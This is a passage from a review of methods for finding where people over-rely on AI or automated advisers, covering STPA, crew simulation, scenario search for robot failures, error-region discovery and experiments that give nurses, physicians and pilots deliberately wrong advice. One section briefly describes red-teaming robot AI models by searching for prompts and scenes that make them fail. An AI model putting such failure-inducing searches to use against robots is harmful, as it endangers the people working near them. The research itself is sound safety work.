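Leveson later developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which people do the searching using a diagram. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the control loop, in which a controller, such as an operator, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and uses the feedback to update a mental model of what the process is doing. An AI adviser would appear in the diagram as another source of feedback to the operator.

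Next, the analysts consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The examples below are about pumping emergency water into a reactor.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not take the action when the process needs it | The pumps fail to start automatically during a leak, and the crew leaves them off |
| The operator takes the action when it does harm | The crew pumps cold water into a vessel that is already cooling too fast under high pressure |
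| The operator takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew starts the pumps after the core has begun to overheat |
| The operator stops the action too soon or continues it too long | The crew cuts the flow while the reactor is still leaking, as at Three Mile Island |

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. A machine's unsafe action might be caused by a faulty sensor or a gap in the software. Calling a person's unsafe action "operator error" does not explain it. Megan France's 2017 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA with questions about human controllers. They cover how the operator chose the action, what the operator believed about the process's state, behavior and surroundings, and where those beliefs came from.

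At Three Mile Island, the answer to the first question is the crew's fear of a full pressurizer. The other questions separate two mistaken beliefs. The crew believed the relief valve was shut, a mistake about the plant's state that came from a misleading light. They also believed a leak would lower the water level, a mistake about the plant's behaviour that came from their training. These beliefs need separate fixes, because a better light would not have corrected the one about water levels.

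Because STPA analysts do not estimate probabilities, they avoid the weakest part of ATHEANA but have no numbers for deciding which unsafe actions to deal with first. The four categories make it hard to overlook a type of unsafe action, but analysts still have to think of the mistaken belief that could lead to it.

Idaho National Laboratory has used STPA on what it calls information automation, systems that collect measurements from a nuclear plant and give each worker the information needed for a job. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) analysed how a typical plant organises preventive maintenance. They diagrammed which departments direct, inform and report to one another, and looked for "ineffective control actions." The analysis produced six system-wide constraints and 27 design requirements.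 The diagram alone showed that some departments at the same level of the organisation had no line of communication between them.

Joe and colleagues also used a related technique to investigate a real event, the unintended start of an emergency diesel generator. Workers had felt pressure to keep to the schedule, which had exposed poor coordination between departments. Neither analysis dealt with an operator deciding whether to accept a recommendation, so they are more useful for tracing where a worker's information comes from and who might know that it is wrong. The number of requirements is evidence that the method produces specific proposals, but not that those proposals would prevent accidents.

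### Simulated crews

Rushby's model barely represents time or physics. A reactor crew's mistakes depend on both, because a slow crew may reach a procedure step after the readings have changed. Researchers at the University of Maryland therefore connected a simulated crew to a simulation of the plant. Their program, ADS-IDAC, is named for the Accident Dynamics Simulator and its model of "information, decision and action in a crew context."

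The inputs are a physical model of the plant, the written procedures, and rules for how operators notice readings, form beliefs and act. The plant model calculates temperatures, pressures and water levels from moment to moment, and the simulated operators respond. Wherever the crew could do more than one thing, the program splits the accident into branches, each with a probability. Branches can differ in how quickly the crew works through the procedure, whether an operator skips a step, or whether an operator relies on a remembered reading instead of looking again. The program calculates the plant's state separately for each branch, so a mistake changes the readings the crew sees next.

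A branching simulation produces a tree of accidents, and analysts can trace any branch that ends in damage back to the decisions that led to it. The simulation can combine a slow crew with a pump that fails late without anyone having suggested it, if the model includes both, whereas an ATHEANA team has to guess that the two make a bad combination.

In his 2009 dissertation at Maryland, Kevin Coyne calibrated and tested the program with performance data from real crews. He concluded that a fairly small number of branching rules could capture a wide range of differences between crews. That is encouraging for modeling differences in pace and style, but predicting a mistaken diagnosis is harder because the program needs to contain the belief that misleads the crew.

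The tree also grows very fast. With two options at each of 20 decisions, there are just over a million branches, and each one needs its own plant simulation. The usual remedy is to drop branches whose probability falls below a cutoff. Three independent events with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of one in a million, so a cutoff of one in 100,000 would remove a branch containing all three, even if together they made a disaster almost certain. One way to avoid this is to start the simulation with the unusual condition already present, such as a failed gauge, and account for its rarity afterwards.

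### Varied failures in shared control of a robot

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for a varied collection of failures rather than only the worst outcome. A search for only the worst outcome tends to return many versions of the same failure. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, for example, the worst case is a person who keeps pushing the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen.

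In the task, the user guides a robot arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles on a table. The robot's software infers from the joystick input which bottle the user wants and helps move the arm there. Each scenario specifies where the bottles stand and how the simulated user steers. The user aims along a straight line to the intended bottle, but the search can shift each of five points on that line sideways by up to 5 centimetres. A scenario scores higher the longer the arm takes, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

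The search sorts the scenarios into a grid. One side of the grid is the distance between the bottles, in 25 steps. The other is the user's total deviation from the straight line, in 100 steps:

deviation = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃² + *d*₄² + *d*₅²)

where each *d* is one of the sideways shifts. Each of the 2,500 cells keeps only the slowest scenario found for it. The program starts with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly, runs it, and stores the result if its cell is empty or holds a faster one. A scenario in one cell can therefore be a stepping stone to a worse one in another.

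After 10,000 scenarios, which took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor, this method had filled 63% of the grid. Random sampling had filled 48%, and a standard optimiser that looks for the single worst case had filled 39%. A filled cell may hold a scenario in which the robot did well, so these figures show how much of the range the designers would know something about, not how many failures were found.

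Random sampling rarely produces scenarios in which the user steers almost perfectly. The total deviation stays under 1 centimetre only when all five shifts are tiny, which happens in about one random scenario in 19,000. The most surprising failure occurred in such a scenario. One bottle stood directly behind the other and the user wanted the far one, but the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there.

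Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failure to the software. Its estimate of the user's goal shifted sharply towards any bottle the arm came near, and the robot's own movement then cancelled the user's input. When they removed the part of the formula that caused this, the arm reached the right bottle. They also found that a user could free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, so a real person would have had to overcome the robot's movement but would not have been permanently stuck.

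They used the same search on a simpler kind of assistance, which averages the user's input with the robot's. The arm could hit an obstacle even when the user was steering well. This could happen when the user steered round one side of the obstacle and the robot round the other. Either path alone was safe, but averaging the two inputs sent the arm straight into the obstacle. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this.

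Longer tasks make the search slow, since each scenario may take minutes to simulate. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict scenario outcomes and used its predictions to search for promising scenarios. They ran only those in the full simulator, then used the results to improve the network. In one task, a person and a robot worked on three objects at the same table, and the robot was supposed to choose an object that the person was not reaching for. The search found a case in which the robot would go to the third object if the person was reaching for either of the other two. The robot set off for the third object, but the person wanted that one, so the robot had to go all the way back.

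The search also exposed errors in the simulator. The simulated arm could not reach some places that the real arm could, and the search had counted these as robot failures. Anyone who runs such a search has to replay its findings before believing them.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The designers' choice of grid determines what kinds of failure they can tell apart. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a grid that sorts failures by how strongly the robot believed in a wrong goal. This separates failures in which the robot misread the person from those in which it read the person correctly but something else went wrong, such as the arm reaching the limit of its joints.

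In 2026, the same research group turned to robots that run on large AI models and take written instructions. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, searched for wordings that describe a task accurately but still make the robot fail. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, kept the instruction fixed and varied the positions of objects, the lighting, the colours and the camera. They then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes. For the strongest of the three models, retraining raised the success rate from 38% to 82% on hard scenes held back for testing and lowered it from 98% to 96% on ordinary tasks.

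Developers can use the difficult scenes to improve a robot, but neither search includes a simulated person. A search for situations that mislead people would also need a different scoring rule. Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times and scored it zero if the robot failed every time, because a scene without any success was no use for retraining. A safety analyst would want to keep scenes in which the robot usually fails, but a scene in which it fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of scoring zero.

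Other groups have put people back into the simulation, at least physically. *GenPHRI* (2026) used AI agents to build 50 caregiving scenarios without human help. Each scenario took about five hours of graphics-processor time to build. They differ in the body part involved, whether the person is sitting or lying, the room layout and the wording of the request. *HRIBench* (2026) tested robots with people in different roles. When a person disrupted the task, the robots often carried on with the original plan and came unsafely close.

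In all of this work the machine misjudges the person, whereas over-reliance means that a person trusts the machine when it is wrong. The simulated joystick user always has the correct bottle as its target and never has to decide whether to believe the robot. To search for over-reliance in the same way, researchers would need a simulated operator that sometimes accepts wrong advice, for the same reasons real operators do.

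Language models are an obvious candidate for simulating operators, since they can play a nurse or a pilot in any situation an analyst can describe. The 2025 paper *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* describes them as a way to generate data on situations that are too dangerous or unethical to observe. It proposes comparing each simulated action with data on human behaviour and adjusting the ones that don't look human. This works where such data exist, but there may be none for rare emergencies, where a simulation would help most. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, but a model's fluent account of a nurse's reasoning is still not evidence that nurses would act that way.

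### Checking the simulated operator against real people

The common objection to all these methods is that their results depend on how accurately they model the human. If the model allows actions that no real operator would take, the search reports unrealistic failures. Bolton and colleagues point out that a pilot can always crash an aircraft, so a search that permits every possible input will always find a crash. The search can also miss real failures when the model allows too few actions. Models based on human thinking have this weakness because they leave out any mental process that nobody has programmed.

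Rushby argued that a rough model is good enough for finding faults, as opposed to proving that there are none. Test pilots are more realistic than his state machine, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. In his view, a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. His evidence came from computer hardware and communication protocols, whose parts are designed to follow written rules. The argument applies only partly to people, who are not designed that way.

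Once researchers have found a suspicious path, they can test it on real people. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a real robot arm and joystick to reproduce some of the failures they had found. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of theirs, with a person copying the simulated user's movements. These tests confirm that the machine would behave as predicted, but not that anyone would move that way unprompted. To test that, researchers have to let participants act as they like. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggested such a study, in which researchers would arrange the objects as in a failure scenario and see whether people did what causes the failure.

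Bhatt and colleagues decided against letting people use the robot freely, because failures were so rare that they would have needed very many participants, and because a robot behaving unexpectedly might hurt someone. Setting up the dangerous situation on purpose mostly solves the first problem. Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 sessions and misleads half the people who meet it. Researchers who waited for it would need about 20,000 sessions to see one failure. If they put 20 people directly into the situation, they could expect about ten. NASA's false engine fire worked this way. Using a simulator also removes the danger.

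Such tests can rule out false alarms, but they can't find failures that the search missed. Rushby's repaired autopilot passed every check until he added one rule to the model, which was that pilots sometimes forget. It then failed in numerous ways. A designer who had stopped before adding that rule would have had no suspicious path to test. Errors that nobody has thought to put into a model have to be found elsewhere, such as in records of the decisions that operators made at work.

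## Finding misplaced reliance in recorded decisions, 2017 to 2026

Records of past decisions can contain mistakes that analysts have not thought of. To search them for over-reliance, analysts need four things about each case: the information available at the time, the adviser's output, the operator's choice and the true answer. A hospital with all four could look for the kinds of patient for whom nurses tended to follow wrong alerts, without first guessing that dialysis was the problem. Early searches left out the operator's choice and covered only the adviser's errors.

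### Cases where the model is confident and wrong

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016, formally published in 2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues developed an algorithm for finding "unknown unknowns," cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Low-confidence errors are easier to deal with because software can pass doubtful cases to a person. In their example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone separates these pictures, so the program later confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

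The search relies on such errors occurring in clusters, and on the data containing features that set the clusters apart. Someone who knows the true answer has to check each case, so the number of checks is limited. The software first groups cases that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It checks one random case from each group, and from then on picks the group with the highest value of

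average payoff so far + allowance for uncertainty

A check scores 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus a penalty for making the check. The allowance for uncertainty is larger for groups with few checks, so the search sometimes returns to a group that looked unpromising. Computer scientists call this a bandit algorithm, because a gambler could use it to choose among slot machines with unknown odds.

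Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the search on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with a model trained on pictures in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The search checked many white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few white cats, which the model had been trained on. It did better than checking pictures at random or checking those least like the training pictures. But the researchers had created the gap in the training data themselves, so the errors were likely to form neat clusters.

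Later work applies the idea to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's wrong answers by topic and by how the model failed. A language model then writes a description of each group, using similar questions that the tested model got right.

These searches find the adviser's errors, but not which of them operators act on. Suppose an adviser makes 100 errors on one type of case and 20 on another. Operators reject 95 of the 100 because the advice is absurd, but they accept 18 of the 20. A search for the adviser's errors would rank the first type higher because it has five times as many, even though it leads to only five wrong decisions and the second leads to 18.

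### Adding the operator

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, looked for groups of cases in which people rely on an AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it. In an earlier study, members of the team had asked participants to work out for themselves where an AI did badly, and only half described the areas accurately. The newer method uses software to find and describe them. In the main test, people had to say whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light, and they could see an AI's answer. The method has five steps:

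1. **Record decisions with and without the AI.** Twenty-five people judged photographs on their own and then with the AI. They pressed a "Use AI Answer" button when the AI had helped and they wanted to adopt its answer.
2. **Represent the cases as points.** A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that photographs with similar content lie close together.
3. **Estimate when people rely on the AI.** The team had both kinds of record for 400 photographs. Software learned from these to predict, for thousands of others, what a person would answer alone and whether that person would use the AI's answer.
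4. **Find regions where that reliance costs accuracy.** A region is a centre point and everything within a certain distance of it. The algorithm looks for a region where a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI," would have produced more right answers than people's usual habits. It then adds further regions one at a time.
5. **Describe each region in words.** A language model reads 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a short description. The software finds an outside case that seems to fit the description and an inside case that doesn't, and the language model revises the text.

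The fourth step depends on how much a region's rule would improve on existing behaviour:

gain = Σ (error under people's usual reliance − error under the region's rule)

The sum covers every case in the region, counting an error as 1 and a right answer as 0. Suppose a region contains 100 photographs, and people alone would be right on 80 of them and the AI on 60. If people normally adopt the AI's answer on all of them, the rule "ignore the AI" gains 20 right answers. If they already ignore the AI, the gain is zero and the algorithm skips the region, although the AI is wrong on 40 of the photographs. The algorithm also requires a minimum gain, limits the size of a region, and favours regions where the same rule suits most cases.

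Participants then train on the descriptions. They learn the AI's overall accuracy and take one lesson per region. In each lesson, they judge a sample case, find out whether they and the AI were right, read the description and the rule, and look through more examples. They repeat any lesson they got wrong.

### Where the training helped

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on the photographs, with about 50 people in each group. They also tested it on multiple-choice exam questions, with advice from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Some participants saw a recommendation about whether to use the AI beside each case, either in addition to the training or instead of it.

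| Condition | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Training plus recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the photographs, training raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. But trained participants also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from accepting more good advice, so the result is not direct evidence that people followed fewer wrong answers.

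On the exam questions, training made no difference. Giving participants recommendations without training seemed to lower their accuracy, though that drop could be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that training could add little because GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants and its explanations often expressed uncertainty.

Another group trained on regions chosen only for the AI's errors. Their accuracy on the photographs was 80.4%, not significantly better than without training. This fits the argument that a search must also consider human behavior, but the group's lessons also left out the descriptions and extra examples, so the comparison can't show which omission explains the result.

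The descriptions may not have mattered much, and people may have learned mainly from the sample photographs and the feedback. One description covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with typical traffic conditions," which would fit a large share of all road photographs. In a separate test, the researchers built artificial data with known regions and checked whether the algorithm recovered them. For the photographs it scored 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

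The gain formula has a more serious weakness for a safety search, which is that the algorithm skips regions where the person and the AI tend to make the same mistake. Neither rule helps there, so the gain is close to zero. These may be the most dangerous cases, because nobody is likely to catch the error. They do occur. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were still right only 28.9% of the time.

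A safety team could instead rank regions by their over-reliance rate, the share of wrong advice that people followed. Comparing this with the share of right advice they followed would help explain the problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both figures. Operators who follow 95% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice are accepting almost everything. Those who follow 60% and 55% are more sceptical but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. The first group might improve if they checked more often, while the second probably needs better evidence to check against. *Beyond AI advice* also finds that a general tendency to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person. People who work with a good AI may therefore get used to accepting nearly everything, which makes its rare errors dangerous.

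### Why the training failed on exam questions

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure on exam questions. They first asked whether the model's errors formed patterns worth teaching. To be worth teaching, a pattern must cover a large share of the model's errors, and the model must be wrong often enough within it to justify a warning. For the second condition, they required at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. In the health questions, two subjects met this threshold and accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. Every mathematics subject met it. A lack of teachable patterns therefore could not explain the failure.

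The automatic descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues scored how well different methods recovered the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). On the mathematics questions, Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 2.4, while giving a newer language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5.

They also thought that accuracy was the wrong test, since a person who realises that the AI is unreliable on a question may still use its answer for lack of a better one. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after training with the original descriptions. Eighteen people became better at predicting when the AI would fail. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and knowing when to distrust an answer is only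 useful if the operator has another way to get one.

The training also made participants worse at anticipating the AI's failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, which the descriptions covered, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Each figure comes from very few questions, but GPT-3.5 got more than half wrong in each of these last two subjects. Stringham and colleagues think people had applied descriptions that didn't really fit. A list of known weaknesses can apparently make people less careful about weaknesses that are not on it.

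The opposite side effect appeared in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), where people who saw an AI's weaknesses early in their training underestimated it and relied on it less.

### Predicting alarm responses from control-room logs

Industrial plants already record much of what operators do. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether such logs could predict who would respond correctly to alarms. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. The participants faced three faults: a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling problem that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

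The researchers extracted measurements from the logs, including the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, how many plant displays the operator opened, and how long the response took. They entered these, along with the type of fault and the support available, into a Bayesian network, a model that combines them into a probability of failure. They trained and tested it on 1,000 random splits of the data.

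The network was right 89.5% of the time. In an average test set of 82 attempts, 23 ended in failure. The network identified 18 of those and raised three or four false alarms. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, was right 86% of the time. Questionnaires about workload and awareness of the situation did not improve on that.

The 89.5% is less impressive than it looks because the type of fault alone was a strong predictor of success. The network's estimates of operators' success rates were about 99% for the first fault, 83% for the second and 35% for the third. A rule that predicted success for the first two and failure for the third would have been right about 82% of the time without any information about behaviour.

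The most informative measurement was the number of alarms over the whole attempt. An operator who is losing control sets off more alarms, and for the third fault, the researchers defined failure as setting off a particular high-temperature alarm. The study therefore does not show that the network could warn a supervisor early enough to help. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the prediction using only the first few minutes of each log.

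One finding from the logistic regression may be more useful for detecting over-reliance. Operators who opened more plant displays tended to make fewer errors, after allowing for the other measurements. Skitka had concluded that people follow false directives mainly because they don't check other instruments, and logging which displays operators open is an easy way to record checking. A plant with an AI adviser could look for situations in which operators accept a recommendation without opening the display that would contradict it. Amazu and colleagues did not try this. Only about a quarter of their participants had AI support, and the network predicted failed alarm responses, whatever their cause.

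### What the records leave out

The correct answer is often missing or arrives late. If a nurse treats a patient because of a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the hospital may never learn whether the alert was right. A search that includes only confirmed cases will miss many errors of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that personal advice and ethical judgements may have no clear standard of correctness. Workplace records also rarely show what the operator would have decided without the AI's recommendation. Mozannar and colleagues had to run an experiment to collect those decisions.

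Rare disasters are a harder problem because, as Stringham and colleagues note, no method can discover a failure pattern that has no examples in the data. Even a pattern with a few examples can be too small to find. In tests of their algorithm, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to contain at least 1% of the cases, so five dialysis patients in 1,000 would be too few. Analysts can lower that limit, but then more of the regions they find will be coincidences. They may do better to search the records for milder versions of a disaster, like the event before Three Mile Island in which operators turned off the emergency cooling without serious harm.

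Updates to the adviser can make the findings obsolete. On the same set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five error patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5 and only one for GPT-4o, a later model. Operators trained on the older list would have distrusted the newer model in the wrong places. After an update, analysts can find the new version's errors by running old cases through it and comparing its answers with the known correct ones. But they can't tell from the old records which of those errors people will follow, because the operators were responding to the old version's answers, wording and reputation. Finding that out requires showing the new errors to people.

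## Tests with deliberately wrong AI advice, 2020 to 2026

Researchers test which errors people will follow by deliberately giving them wrong advice and recording what they do. NASA's false engine fire was an early example. In recent tests, nurses, doctors and pilots receive advice from an AI system, or from something they believe to be one. Some researchers plant the errors, while others choose cases that a real system gets wrong.

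Since 2020, a group at Ohio State University has developed a version of these tests called Joint Activity Testing. The researchers choose cases in which the adviser's output is good, mediocre or badly wrong. They compare how people judge the cases with and without the adviser, and report the results separately for each type of case. David Woods, a member of the group, had earlier criticised risk analysts for studying only textbook accidents.

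### The Ohio State study of nurses

In 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods published a test with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the group's earlier tests had involved 20 to 30 people. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good ratings would be high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

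The screen always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. In one condition, it also showed the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, as a percentage with a solid red bar. In a second, the AI marked the data that mattered most. A third included both the estimate and the marks, and a fourth had no AI.

The three researchers' AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the decline as a degradation of over 100%.

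A fall of more than 100% sounds impossible, but the figure is not a share of correct answers. It compares the change in participants' concern with how well they could tell emergencies from non-emergencies on their own. Roughly:

effect = (shift in concern towards the right answer) ÷ (average concern for emergencies − average concern for non-emergencies, both without AI)

Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for non-emergencies, a gap of 3 points. If a falsely reassuring prediction lowers their concern for an emergency from 7 to 3.7, the effect is −3.3 ÷ 3, or −110%. At −100%, nurses would be as concerned about the emergency as they normally are about a non-emergency, and below −100% they would be less concerned.

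The percentages depend on how far apart the nurses' ratings were to begin with. If they had differed by only 1 point, a shift of 1.1 points would also count as −110%. The participants rated their concern rather than choosing a treatment, so the figures do not show how many patients would have been harmed.

When a misleading prediction accompanied a case that nurses found easy, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The algorithm struggled with these cases, so nurses could in principle have corrected its errors, but further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

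An average would have hidden this, because if nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and the tenth made it 108% worse, the average would still be an improvement of about 43%. The rating scale may explain part of the imbalance between gains and losses, since a nurse who already rates an emergency at 8 out of 10 can raise the rating by only 2 points but can lower it by much more.

The study's twelve licensed nurses are too few to support separate conclusions about working nurses. Participants also saw only what was on the screen and could not examine a patient, which is how Adam Hart in Henderson found his patient's dialysis catheter.

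### What people would have done without the advice

Many tests have no unaided group, so they cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

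The score covers all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, physicians given the wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases than the comparison group, which had correct advice throughout. If physicians with no AI would also have scored 28 points lower than that group on those cases, the wrong advice merely failed to help.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known mammography experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of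 the time when it was wrong.

The radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong AI suggestions than with correct ones, but according to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists working without AI. If the same radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, most of the 60-point difference came from correct suggestions helping them.

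In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) hid the AI's advice in some consultations to get a baseline. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses during every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only 140. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

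Without the hidden condition, a reader might have attributed all of the matching errors to the assistant. The difference is 17 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +37), so the assistant may not have misled anyone. These cases were chosen for their difficulty, and the same misleading symptoms may often have led both the physicians and the assistant to the same errors.

Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain was largest in the hardest quarter of cases, while in the easiest quarter they did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. This resembles the Ohio State result, but Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that unaided physicians had diagnosed well. If those physicians were lucky on some cases, the assistant would appear to do harm on those cases even if it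 had no effect.

AI can also mislead operators by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This supports Skitka's conclusion that people often fail to check the evidence, although ten readers are a small sample.

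Wrong advice can also mislead people when they believe it comes from a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A hospital might therefore gain little by replacing an AI adviser with a human who is no more accurate.

### Two simulated crashes

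In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a private laboratory, tested 23 pilots in a flight simulator. The two simulated take-offs were modelled on real accidents and set at the airport in Telluride, Colorado, which is surrounded by mountains. The aircraft was a fully loaded Beech G36, and the temperature was 39°C, which thins the air and weakens the climb.

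In the first scenario, the engine was partly failing, and the right decision was not to take off. The only sign of the failure was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute, when a pilot should expect at least 2,650. In the second, the aircraft was sound, but the wind favoured a runway that led straight into a canyon. The pilot also had to take off with the wing flaps up, as the aircraft's 419-page handbook requires in such conditions, although most pilots learn in aircraft that take off better with the flaps slightly lowered.

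The researchers randomly assigned each pilot one of two assistants. One was their own system, LISA, which compares the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings unprompted. The other was Claude 3 Opus, an older language model from Anthropic, which could draw on aircraft manuals and other aviation material but responded only to questions.

| | Pilots with LISA | Pilots with the language model |
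|---|---|---|
| Refused to take off with the failing engine | 80% | 0% |
| Cleared the mountains in the second scenario | 100% | 36% |

Nine of the 11 pilots who had the language model did not use it in the second scenario, after it had been little help in the first. The other two used it, received false information about the flaps, and crashed. The model had apparently applied the rule for common training aircraft to the Beech, the same mistake most of the pilots were inclined to make. Arnold and colleagues describe the result as a false answer putting a pilot's doubts to rest.

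An adviser could plausibly cause an accident this way, and the search by Mozannar and colleagues would tend to miss it because the person and the AI share the error. But the experiment does not prove that the answers caused the crashes. Both pilots who consulted the model crashed, but so did five of the nine who did not. With seven crashes among 11 pilots, there is a 38% chance that two pilots picked at random would both have crashed.

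The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so it does not show whether the pilots would have been safer with no assistant than with the language model. The nine pilots who ignored the model come closest to such a group, but they chose to ignore it and may have differed from the other two. The results are good evidence that LISA's warnings were more useful than a language model that waited for questions, at least in two scenarios well suited to the warnings.

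### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on an adviser when they are in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, saw the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI made plenty of errors on images unlike those it had learned from, so the researchers did not plant any.

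To measure reliance, they compared each expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final one:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Reliance ranges from 0, when the expert keeps the first estimate, to 1, when the expert adopts the AI's. An expert who estimates 20% alone, then settles on 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%, has a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

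The formula ignores direction, so an expert who moves from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, still gets a reliance of 0.25. Some of the measured reliance may therefore be ordinary variation between two sessions. A separate statistical model that accounts for direction also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure (0.48, compared with 0.41), so the increase is probably real.

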